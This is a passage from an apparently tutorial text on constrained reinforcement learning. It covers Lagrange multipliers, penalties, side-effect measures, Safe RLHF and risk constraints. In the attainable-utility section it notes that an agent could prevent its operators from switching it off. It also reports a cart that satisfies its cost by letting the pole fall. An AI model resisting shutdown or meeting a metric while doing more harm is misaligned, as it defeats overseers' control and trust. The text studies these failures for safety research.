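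Sometimes no policy satisfies the budget. If driving slowly caused 0.6 units of wear per step, even the most careful policy would cost 6, and the linear program would have no solution. With a single budget, this is easy to check by solving the ordinary MDP that minimises cost and comparing the result with ĉ. But the check requires the transition probabilities, so an agent that is still learning them cannot be sure that its task is possible.

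### The price of a unit of cost

Every linear program has a companion, its dual. For the CMDP, the dual is to

minimise Σ b₀(s) V(s) + ĉλ, subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) − λC(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) for every s and a, with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward deducted for each unit of cost. Once λ is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can obtain from state s after these deductions. The term ĉλ adds back the deduction that a fully used budget ĉ would incur.

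For the rover, a fast step earns 10 − λ after the charge and a slow step earns 2. Since discounted steps add up to 10, the quantity to minimise is

D(λ) = 10 × max(10 − λ, 2) + 5λ.

D equals 100 − 5λ when λ is below 8 and 20 + 5λ when λ is above 8. It therefore falls to its minimum of 60 at λ = 8 and then rises.

| Price λ | Net reward, fast step | Net reward, slow step | Best choice | Reward before the charge | Cost | D(λ) |
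|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | fast | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | fast | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | fast | 100 | 10 | 65 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | either | 20 to 100 | 0 to 10 | 60 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | slow | 20 | 0 | 65 |
| 12 | −2 | 2 | slow | 20 | 0 | 80 |

For any finite CMDP that has a solution, the minimum equals the best reward in the original problem. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proves the same for a wider class of problems under suitable conditions. The multiplier also gives the extra reward available from a looser budget. With a budget of 6 instead of 5, the rover could earn 68. From a budget of 10 upwards, the limit no longer matters and the multiplier is zero.

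### Why a fixed penalty does not work

Subtracting a penalty for wear from the reward cannot replace the constraint here, because no penalty singles out the best policy. As the table shows, with any penalty below 8 the rover always drives fast and uses twice its budget, while with any penalty above 8 it always drives slowly and gives up two thirds of the reward. At exactly 8 the two actions tie, so the best policy, an even split between them, scores no higher than any other mixture or than always choosing the same action.

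Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough the *scalarization fallacy*, and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt. Similarly, the agent needs the policy that would still be best if λ were free to change. *ReLOAD* (2023) notes that a single reward does come close to the right answer when the limit is extreme and one signal dominates. For the rover, such limits would be budgets near 0 or near 10.

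Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that such problems can arise naturally. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing evenly at random between the available moves divides its time equally among the three places, which is the best it can do. However, under any fixed weighting of the three rewards, the robot can earn just as much by settling into a routine that visits at most one of the regions.

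Their solution is to let the price keep moving while the agent acts. The agent first learns what to do at every price. Then λ rises whenever recent behaviour has fallen short of a requirement, and falls whenever it has done better than required. The rover would drive fast until λ passed 8, then slowly until it dropped below 8 again, and over time it would do each about half the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1, and that the reward comes within a margin of the best possible that shrinks with the size of the price adjustments. The policy in use at any one moment may still be far from optimal. (Deep reinforcement learning adjusts multipliers in a similar way while it trains neural networks.)

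They also point out that good penalty coefficients depend on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. Suppose we change the example so that each fast step has a 10 per cent chance of permanently jamming the wheels, after which the rover earns nothing and causes no further wear. The rewards, costs and budget stay the same. The linear program now gives 5 fast visits and 0.5 slow ones, for a reward of 51, and the multiplier falls from 8 to 6.2. With a penalty of 7, the rover would always drive slowly if the wheels can jam, and always drive fast, at twice the budget, if they can't.

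### What happens when the budget is tight

Lee and colleagues give an upper limit on λ that requires much less knowledge:

λ ≤ Rmax / (τ(1 − γ)).

Rmax is the largest reward for a single step, assuming no reward is negative. The slack τ is the largest safety margin available, which is the budget minus the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. For example, a budget of 100 and a minimum cost of 30 leave a slack of 70.

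If the budget is lowered by τ, some policy can still meet it, and the best reward falls by at least λτ. That fall cannot exceed the most that any policy could earn, Rmax/(1 − γ), so λ is at most Rmax/(τ(1 − γ)). For the rover, this limit is 10/(5 × 0.1) = 20, while the true λ is 8. The limit is loose because it allows for a loss of all 100 units of reward, whereas lowering the budget from 5 to 0 loses only 40.

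As the slack shrinks, the limit on λ grows without bound. With a budget of 0.1, the limit is 1,000, although the optimal λ is still 8. With a budget of zero, every λ of 8 or more minimises the dual, so no finite limit could cover them all. If slow driving caused 0.6 units of wear, no policy would meet the budget of 5, the dual would have no minimum, and λ would rise forever.

Tight budgets therefore make learning harder, because a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can make a possible task look impossible, or the reverse. They also make approximate planning harder, since Lee and colleagues' bound on their method's error grows with the size of λ, and so with 1/τ.

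### Constraints and penalties in practice

Many designers still use fixed penalties because a penalised objective works with any standard training method. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They discuss deep learning in general and their experiments do not involve agents, but the problems are much the same in reinforcement learning.

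In a CMDP, the right multiplier on cost puts the best policy within the budget among those that maximise the penalised reward, because the problem can be written as a linear program. This is not guaranteed with neural networks. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x within a limit. Whatever the weight of the penalty on sin x, the penalised objective is lowest at one end of the range or the other, and never at the correct answer in between.

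Penalties are also laborious to tune. In one experiment, a systematic search for a penalty that would set at least half of a network's parameters to zero took seven full training runs, whereas a method with an adjustable multiplier needs only one. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. When Ramirez and colleagues used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for adjusting a multiplier, 15 came within a percentage point, with an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, so the experiment is evidence that penalties are inconvenient, but not that they cannot work.

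Their point about accountability may matter more for safety. An inspector can check whether wear stays below 5, and anyone who raises that limit has visibly relaxed the requirement. Lowering the penalty on wear from 9 to 7 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

### Could a better reward make constraints unnecessary?

The opposing view is that a constraint is only a sign of a badly chosen reward. It draws on Richard Sutton's 2004 *reward hypothesis*, which states that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If so, a designer who cares about wear should be able to write a reward that reflects it.

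In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the assumptions behind the hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between uncertain outcomes, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest experience can represent it if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth requires that adding the same experience before two possible futures changes the strength of the preference between them only by a discount factor.

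Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can break two of the classic axioms, independence and continuity, and the rover's goal breaks both. Independence requires that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C. Let A be the even split (reward 60, cost 5), B "always fast" (100, 10) and C "always slow" (20, 0). The rover's operator prefers A to B, because B exceeds the budget of 5. A coin toss between A and C has a reward of 40 and a cost of 2.5, while one between B and C has a reward of 60 and a cost of 5. Both are within budget, so the operator prefers the toss that includes B. Continuity requires some mixture of A and B to be exactly as good as C. No such mixture exists, because A alone is better than C, and adding any share of B exceeds the budget and makes the mixture worse than C.

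*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats this result as a defect of the reward hypothesis, because some goals, such as foraging half the time, can be met only by a random policy, and no single reward maximised on average can represent them. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* also shows that a class of goals that includes CMDPs cannot be formulated as maximising a fixed reward. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the defect is in the goal, since it is odd to accept a cost of 5 but refuse 5.01 however large the reward. On this view, if wear matters only because new wheels cost money, the operator should subtract their price from the rover's reward instead of limiting wear. That seems right for wheels and tolls, and Ramirez and colleagues agree that penalties suit soft preferences. It is less convincing where a law or the capacity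 of a battery sets the limit, or where nobody can put a price on the harm.

Another defence is to change the state instead of the goal. Szepesvári claims only that a CMDP cannot become an ordinary MDP with the *same* states and actions. If the state includes the unspent budget, as it did for the rover with a memory, an ordinary reward can express the constraint. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes one such method, published by Sootla and colleagues in 2022, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget runs out. The 2026 paper's own method uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes its regret easier to control.

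The enlarged state gives the agent more to learn, and the infinite penalty is stricter because it limits the cost of every run rather than the average cost. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that a large enough finite penalty on runs that go over budget also keeps the average cost within it, but the resulting policy is not necessarily the best one for the average budget. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward as an expression in a language, whose meaning is a set of preferences. Richer languages can express more. One of their examples adds a running total to the state so that a designer can ask for a quantity to stay within a given range.

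So the hypothesis holds if the designer may enlarge the state, but fails for an average budget if the states have to stay as they are. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints, but still recommends working on methods for a single reward, because algorithms for CMDPs can use them as components. According to the meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020), constraints can typically go into the reward, but stating them directly is often much easier. This is especially true before the agent has learned its environment. An operator can say how much wear the wheels can take before the rover has driven anywhere, but the corresponding penalty per unit of wear is 8 or 6.2 depending on whether fast driving jams the wheels, which someone would first have to find out.

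## What the cost should measure and how strict the limit should be

The designer of a constrained MDP must choose what the cost function measures and whether the limit applies to the average run, to every run or to something in between. If either choice is poor, the agent can stay within the limit and still destroy itself.

### What designers have charged for

The simplest costs count a resource, such as tolls or battery power. In one test by Kim and colleagues, a robot uses 1 unit of battery power for every action except waiting at its charging station. They discount costs at the same rate as rewards, which fits a battery badly because the robot's remaining budget then grows by a factor of 1/γ on every step it waits at the station. They admit that this exponential recharging may seem odd, and offer the alternative of leaving battery costs undiscounted, at 1 for each unit used and −1 for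 each unit recharged.

Damage is harder to use as a cost, since an agent that has incurred it may already be broken. Designers therefore often assign a cost to being near danger. For a grid with a cliff, Lee and colleagues set the cost at 2 on the cliff and the squares next to it, 1 on squares two steps away and 0 elsewhere. For a cart that has to keep a pole upright, their cost is the cart's distance from the middle of its track. Being two squares from a cliff is harmless in itself, but a cost there makes sense because the agent sometimes slips. The drawback is that the cost also keeps the agent out of places where it would have been safe.

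Some harms need separate budgets because reducing one does not make up for more of another. Suppose a rover may cause up to 5 units of wheel wear and use up to 5 units of battery power on a mission. With a single budget of 10 for the sum, it could cause 9 units of wear as long as it used only 1 unit of power, even though the unused power cannot repair its wheels. Two separate limits prevent this. However, each added limit can exclude more policies, and eventually none may be left.

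### Charging for effects on the world

A designer cannot list every object that a robot should leave intact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for a general measure of disruption instead. They compare the state s that the agent has brought about with a baseline state s′, and ask how many other states have become harder to reach:

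d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max{ reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0 }.

Here |S| is the number of states, x ranges over all states, and reach(s, x) is, in the simplest version, the highest probability of ever getting from s to x under any policy. Suppose the rover stands at the top of the middle column and turns south into soft sand. If it had stayed put, which is the baseline, it could reach all 15 squares of the grid. From the sand it can reach only the square it is in, so the cost is 14/15, or about 0.93. On firm ground the same move has a cost of 0.

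The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt will then put it back, because in the baseline the vase breaks. Comparing each action only with doing nothing on that one step removes both incentives, but it misses delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent places it on the belt, unless the agent also simulates what happens next.

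Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to distinguish between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred, which a simple test of whether the baseline is still reachable cannot do. But relative reachability distinguishes them only weakly. Suppose a room holds many vases that the robot can break but not repair. Breaking the first puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, the second another quarter, and the third an eighth. The total never exceeds 1, so a budget of 1 would allow the robot to break them all.

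Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure the agent's ability to earn rewards instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of the i-th kind that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

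Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The cost counts both gains and losses in how much reward the agent can collect. If it counted only losses, an agent that expected its operators to switch it off could prevent this without incurring any cost, because staying on increases the reward it can collect.

Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the rover spends at the depot, the ground is soft and γ is 0.9. From the top of the middle column, four moves from the depot, the rover could collect 5.90 after doing nothing for a step, 6.56 after moving east and 0 after moving south, where it would sink. The penalty is therefore 0.11 for moving east and 1 for moving south. The auxiliary rewards can be random. In Turner and colleagues' small gridworlds, five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent side effects, presumably because an agent that has wrecked something important becomes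 worse at almost any task.

Both measures have the right form for a CMDP cost. Attainable utility preservation, as Turner and colleagues call their method, already assigns a number to each action in each state. Relative reachability does too, once one averages over chance, if the baseline is a single step of doing nothing. (If the baseline is a whole run of doing nothing, the state also has to record what would have happened.)

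Both measures depend on the transition probabilities, which is a more serious problem for exploration. Lee and colleagues assume that the agent knows its costs in advance, but a rover that doesn't know whether the ground is soft cannot know whether driving onto it has a cost of 0.93 or zero. It can at best average over its beliefs about the ground. Turner and colleagues' learning agent acted at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes to learn the auxiliary values. They say they are concerned with how the final policy behaves, not with accidents during training.

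Choosing a budget is also difficult. In the example, every move towards the depot has a cost of 0.11, so a complete delivery by the detour has a total cost of 0.89 without discounting, nearly as much as sinking. With a discount factor of 0.996, which worked best in one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the cost of a delivery would be only 0.03.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to subtract their measure from the reward. They argue that a constraint is too inflexible, since a robot that may never do anything irreversible cannot break eggs for an omelette even if its owner wants one. This is a good argument against a budget of zero. A larger budget would allow the robot to break the eggs, but if the task didn't use all of it, the robot could also break a vase to save a second, without penalty. A penalty with the right weight discourages breaking the vase and still permits the omelette. Turner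 and colleagues found that with a weight above 1 their agent never finished its task. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the method offers no principled way to choose a weight that meets a given safety target, and they propose adjusting the weight after each observed outcome.

Outside toy environments, it may not be clear what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna's talk slides (Future of Life Institute, 2019) list this as an open question and give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing.

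### Learning the cost from demonstrations

People can sometimes behave safely without being able to write down the rule they follow. The safe distance between cars merging on a motorway, for instance, depends on speed, traffic and weather. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer such rules from records of expert behaviour. These methods assume that the reward is known and look for the constraint that explains why the expert did not earn more of it.

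The learner alternates between two steps. It trains an agent to maximise reward under the constraints found so far, and then looks for a cost function that separates the agent's behaviour from the expert's. In the version that *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses, the new cost function c is the one that maximises

J(agent, c) − J(expert, c),

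where J is the expected total of c under each policy. Suppose an experienced operator always drives the rover round by the detour. In the first round the learner has no constraints, so its agent takes the direct route. The operator never crosses the dark squares, so the learner marks them as costly and trains the agent again. It stops when the agent drives as the operator does.

Such demonstrations contain no information about places where the expert had no reason to go. If a patch of sand lies off every efficient route, an expert would avoid it whether or not it was dangerous. Several cost functions can therefore fit the same data. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by learning a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single estimate. A cautious agent could then also avoid places that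 might be forbidden.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) combine task reward and estimated safety into one score for each action. They say they aim to balance caution against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps, so their method does not treat the expert's demonstrations as a strict limit.

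Someone must still have explored first, because the operator had to learn somehow that the dark ground was dangerous. The learner's agent also starts by driving straight across it, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator.

### Learning the cost from human ratings

For language models, the cost function has to score text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, usually with a single score for overall quality. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69 per cent) and safety (67 per cent) separately than when they gave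 one overall preference (62 per cent).

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. The cost model learns to give the more harmful of two answers the higher number, with positive numbers for harmful answers and negative numbers for harmless ones. Zero marks the boundary, and the size of the number indicates how far an answer is from it. When they used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

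Dai and colleagues first stated the goal as a cost of at most 0 for every answer. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training. They applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small model even at the time. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human raters also found the model more helpful. They then tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

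A limit on the average cost is weaker here than for wheel wear, because harmless answers have negative costs. Nine answers with a cost of −2 offset one with a cost of 18. A model could make up for a very harmful answer by being exceptionally harmless elsewhere, which would not be an acceptable safety policy. The low rate of harmful answers suggests that this was uncommon.

Later methods tighten the safety limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model meets the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that handle images as well as text.

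Others question how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained only for helpfulness still beat the starting model on harmlessness in 60.7 per cent of comparisons. Safe RLHF reached 76.5 per cent and the paper's own method 82.1 per cent, with slightly better helpfulness. However, when Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model only for helpfulness in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its safety fell far below the required level.

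Chen and colleagues are mainly concerned with violations during training, which relate more closely to exploration. A method with an adjustable multiplier can finish training within the limit after breaking it many times along the way, when people are already reading the model's answers. With high probability, their algorithm keeps every version of the model it tries within the limit. It starts from a version known to be safe, estimates the safety margin pessimistically and takes smaller steps as the margin shrinks.

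In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and simulated raters, none of the versions this method produced broke the limit, while 43.5 per cent of those from a multiplier-based method did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the multiplier-based method, whose versions within the limit averaged 2.86. The experiment adjusted only eight parameters. The number of human judgements in the theoretical guarantee is very large, and its leading term grows by a factor of 256 each time the permitted error halves.

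### Harms that the cost misses or registers too late

A constrained agent has no reason to avoid a harm outside its cost function unless the reward discourages it. Even then, a tighter cost limit can increase that harm, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment with a cart balancing a pole. The cost depended on the cart's distance from the middle of its track, and the reward deducted 1 whenever the pole fell or the cart left the track. When Lee and colleagues lowered the limit from 50 to 30, the average cost fell from 30.2 to 7.0, but the average deduction for failures rose from 0.5 to 3.2. The cart stayed close to the middle by letting the pole fall more often, so anyone who looked only at the cost would have thought it had become safer.

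A learned cost also has gaps. Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly classified 95.6 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85 per cent in the next two. Their method rates each exchange separately, so it assigns no cost to harm that develops over a longer conversation. To find missing harms, researchers attacked the model before the second and third rounds and added the successful prompts to the training data. This works for a chatbot, whose operators can correct it after a bad answer, but not for a rover that is destroyed by a hazard its cost function omitted.

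Turner and colleagues object to constraints in general because designers may be unable to specify all the relevant ones. Designers could partly address this by giving known dangers their own budgets and adding a general measure of impact for the rest, though such a measure would bring the difficulties described above.

Even with a complete cost function, an agent may learn of a danger too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022), an action costs 1 if it leads to an unsafe state, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the transition probabilities could plan to avoid unsafe states, but one that is still learning observes only zero costs until it reaches one.

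Zhang and Guo therefore train a classifier to distinguish actions in runs that ended badly from actions in runs of all kinds. Let F be its output for an action in a given state, rescaled to lie between 0 and ½. Then F/(1 − F) estimates the probability that the action leads to an unsafe state. The agent uses this probability as its cost and ends a run early when the probability passes a threshold. It can then recognise danger several steps ahead, even in states it has not visited before. But the classifier needs examples of accidents, and Zhang and Guo accept that the agent cannot avoid having some at first. Lee and colleagues' cost for approaching the cliff gives a similar warning without any accidents, because the designer already knows where the cliff is.

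### Limits on averages, bad runs and single steps

Suppose destroying the rover has a cost of 1,000 and the limit on expected cost is 10. A policy that destroys the rover in 1 per cent of runs and otherwise incurs no cost has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the constraint permits it. Liu and colleagues call such limits soft because they allow costs far above the limit as long as these are rare enough.

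The limit can instead apply to every run, or to all but a small share of runs, which is called a chance constraint. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives algorithms for chance constraints and for limits on the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The CVaR at level 0.1 is the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs. A designer can also limit the cost of each step, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes from limiting the cumulative cost.

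The table applies these limits to three policies. The first is the gamble with the rover. The second causes 1 unit of wear per step for 12 steps on every run. The third also causes 1 unit per step, but takes 5 steps in 90 per cent of runs and 20 steps in the rest.

| Limit | Rare destruction | Steady wear | Occasional long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 10 | permitted (10) | forbidden (12) | permitted (6.5) |
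| Cost at most 10 on every run | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Cost at most 10 in at least 95% of runs | permitted (99%) | forbidden (0%) | forbidden (90%) |
| Average of the worst 10% of runs at most 10 | forbidden (100) | forbidden (12) | forbidden (20) |
| Cost at most 1 on each step | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

The chance constraint permits the gamble because it doesn't account for how far a bad run exceeds the limit. The per-step limit suits quantities such as speed or temperature, where a single high value does the harm, but it allows wear to accumulate indefinitely.

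A CVaR limit forbids the gamble in the table, but it would allow the same gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction, because the worst tenth of runs would then have an average cost of exactly 10. For an all-or-nothing harm like this one, limiting the CVaR at level 0.1 amounts to dividing the budget for expected cost by ten. CVaR has a clearer advantage when costs vary by degree, because it then focuses the limit on the runs that do the most damage.

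The average can hide these runs in practice too. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks to identify policies that meet the limit on average cost but exceed it in their worst 10 per cent of episodes. They point out that the usual reports of average cost do not reveal such policies. Rare events are also hard to learn about, and *BCPPO* (2026) notes that they leave some cost estimates with little data. Tests also provide little data on rare events. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy destroys the rover in fewer than one run in a thousand, an operator would need about 3,000 runs without a loss.

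A limit on average cost can still be strict about destruction if the cost function is chosen well. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews how the common forms of limit relate mathematically. In a simple case, a separate cost equals 1 if the rover is destroyed and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total of this cost is the probability of destruction, so a budget of 0.0001 allows an average of one loss in 10,000 runs. This is usually better than keeping wear and destruction under one budget and raising the cost of destruction from 1,000 to 100,000, because a rover that lowered its risk of destruction could then accept more wear and stay within the budget.

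Limits on every run are the only ones in the table that completely rule out rare overruns of the total, but often no policy can meet them. If a gust of wind could wreck a helicopter on any flight, the only policy that meets a zero-damage limit is to stay on the ground.

### Forbidding an action outright

A designer may want to exclude a particular action in a particular state, whatever its reward. Kim and colleagues suggest leaving the cost undiscounted and setting the budget below the cost of that action, so that ĉ < C(s, a). Discounting would shrink later costs. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 1, an agent that waited 22 steps could take an action that costs 10, because the discounted cost would then be 0.98.

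Giving an action a cost above the budget forbids it if the limit applies to every run. But Kim and colleagues limit the expected cost, which only makes the action rare. If the action costs 10 and the budget is 1, the agent may still take it once every ten runs on average. As long as no cost is negative, the expected number of uses per run is at most the budget divided by the action's cost, ĉ/C(s, a). To rule the action out under an average limit, the designer has to give it a separate cost with a budget of zero or remove it from the actions available in that state.

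Either method also stops the agent from learning what the action does. If the dark ground is firm, a rover that is not allowed to cross it will never learn that.

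## Bayesian learning under a cost budget

Unlike a ban, a budget above zero lets the rover incur some cost to find out what the dark ground is made of. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the ground is to be firm, how many deliveries remain and what else the rover could do with the same units of cost. A Bayes-optimal agent already makes such calculations for reward. Kim and colleagues worked out how to make them within a cost budget, and Lee and colleagues later made the computation much faster.

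### Beliefs as counts

Both methods start from the partially observable MDP (POMDP), a model for planning when the agent cannot see part of the state. A robot that does not know which room it is in, for example, plans with a belief about its position and updates that belief after each observation. In Kim and colleagues' version, the hidden part of the state is the set of transition probabilities, which are fixed, and the agent updates its belief about them whenever it acts and sees the result. The Bayes-optimal agent plans over its future beliefs, so it is doing a form of POMDP planning.

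The agent represents its belief as counts, one for each combination of state, action and possible next state. Each transition it observes adds one to the matching count. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over unknown probabilities. The expected probability of a transition is its count divided by the total for that state and action.

Suppose every move either works or slips, with the same unknown slip probability everywhere. The agent can then track its belief with two counts, one for slips and one for successful moves. If both counts start at 1, it expects to slip half the time. After ten moves with two slips, the counts are 3 and 9, and the expected slip probability is 3/12, or 25 per cent. Before its next move, the agent can work out that another slip would raise this to 4/13, about 31 per cent, and that a successful move would lower it to 3/13, about 23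 per cent.

Without such a simplification, the number of counts is the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That makes 50 for an environment with five states and two actions, and 348,480 for one with 264 states and five actions.

### The remaining budget

The agent also has to keep track of how much it may still spend. If d is the remaining budget before an action, the remaining budget afterwards is

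d′ = (d − C(s, a)) / γ,

starting from d = ĉ. With a budget of 10, a cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it becomes (10 − 1)/0.99 ≈ 9.09. The division by γ is there because a cost on the next step counts for only 0.99 of the same cost now, so the 9 units that are left will cover slightly more. At this rate, a budget of 10 pays for ten costly steps in a row and about half of an eleventh. A budget of 100 never runs out, since (100 − 1)/0.99 is 100 again.

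The state for planning now consists of the visible state, the counts and the remaining budget. A plan over such states includes an experiment only if that is the best use of the budget. Suppose the rover can press one wheel into the dark ground before driving onto it. The test carries no risk, always gives the right answer and causes 1 unit of wear. The rover assigns a 10 per cent probability to the ground being firm, which would raise its reward by 2.51 on each remaining delivery. With n deliveries left, the test is worth 0.1 × 2.51 × n, or about 0.25n. If the rover could use the same unit of wear to drive fast elsewhere and earn 8, the test is worthwhile only when at least 32 deliveries remain. If the wear budget had no other use, the test would be worthwhile for a single delivery. With a budget of zero, the rover could not run the test.

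### CBEETLE: many small linear programs

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, CBEETLE, adds a cost budget to BEETLE, a Bayesian planner from 2006. CBEETLE plans before the agent starts. It first simulates an agent to collect sample points, each consisting of a state, a set of counts and a remaining budget.

For each state, CBEETLE keeps a list of plans. Each plan has two functions of the unknown transition probabilities, which give its expected total reward and expected total cost. Averaging each function over the agent's current belief about these probabilities gives the total reward and cost the agent should expect from the plan.

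The algorithm improves these lists by working backwards in steps called backups. In each backup, it takes a sample point and, for each action, solves a small linear program to choose a plan for every possible next state and divide the remaining budget among those states. It then solves a second small program to find the best action that the budget allows, or the best random mix of actions, like the rover's even split between fast and slow driving. With one cost function, the mix never needs more than two actions, so a backup adds at most two plans to the list.

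The budget only has to hold on average over the possible next states. If two next states are equally likely and 5 units remain, a plan may allocate 8 units to one and 2 to the other.

Exact planning would still be impossible, because the paired functions are polynomials whose number of terms grows exponentially with the number of backups. CBEETLE therefore approximates each function by a combination of a fixed set of simple terms, 50 in the maze test below. Kim and colleagues warn that a plan based on these approximations can exceed the budget.

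### CBRL-ALP: one large linear program

Lee and colleagues' CBRL-ALP (constrained Bayesian reinforcement learning via approximate linear programming) solves a single large linear program instead. In principle, the linear program for a CMDP works unchanged if each combination of a state and a belief is treated as one state. But the counts that make up a belief can grow forever, so there are infinitely many beliefs. CBRL-ALP keeps only a sample of them, which in most of the tests came from an agent that acted at random for 50 steps.

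After an observation, the agent's updated belief is usually missing from the sample. In an ordinary POMDP with a few hidden states, a planner can write the missing belief as a weighted average of sampled ones, but there is no straightforward way to do this with Dirichlet distributions. CBRL-ALP instead lets the agent move to a sampled belief within a distance ε of the correct one, choosing at random but favouring the closest. Suppose the correct counts are 4 slips and 9 successes, and the sample contains only (3, 9) and (4, 10). The agent moves to one of these, so its new counts either leave out a slip it observed or include a success that never happened.

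The solution is a finite controller, in effect a table with one row for each pair of a state and a sampled belief. Each row gives the probability of each action. At run time, the agent draws an action from its current row, observes the next state, draws a nearby belief and moves to the row for that state and belief. All the heavy computation happens before the agent takes its first step.

However, the agent can never become more certain than the most precise belief in its sample. If that belief is based on 50 moves and the true slip probability is 0.2, its estimate is typically off by about 0.06. Another 2,000 moves cannot improve the estimate, because the table has no rows for a more precise belief.

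### Results on four test problems

The agents in these tests had little to learn, because they knew everything about each environment except the slip probabilities. The "tied" prior assumed one unknown slip probability for all actions, while the "semi" prior gave each action its own, which made two unknowns in the chain, five in the maze and four at the cliff. Kim and colleagues did not test completely unknown transitions, because even BEETLE, working without a budget, had failed to learn a near-optimal policy there.

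The chain has five states in a row. Action 1 moves the agent one state along and earns 10 at the far end, while action 2 returns it to the start and earns 2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and makes the other action's move. Action 1 costs 1 and action 2 is free, so with γ = 0.99 the highest possible total cost is 100.

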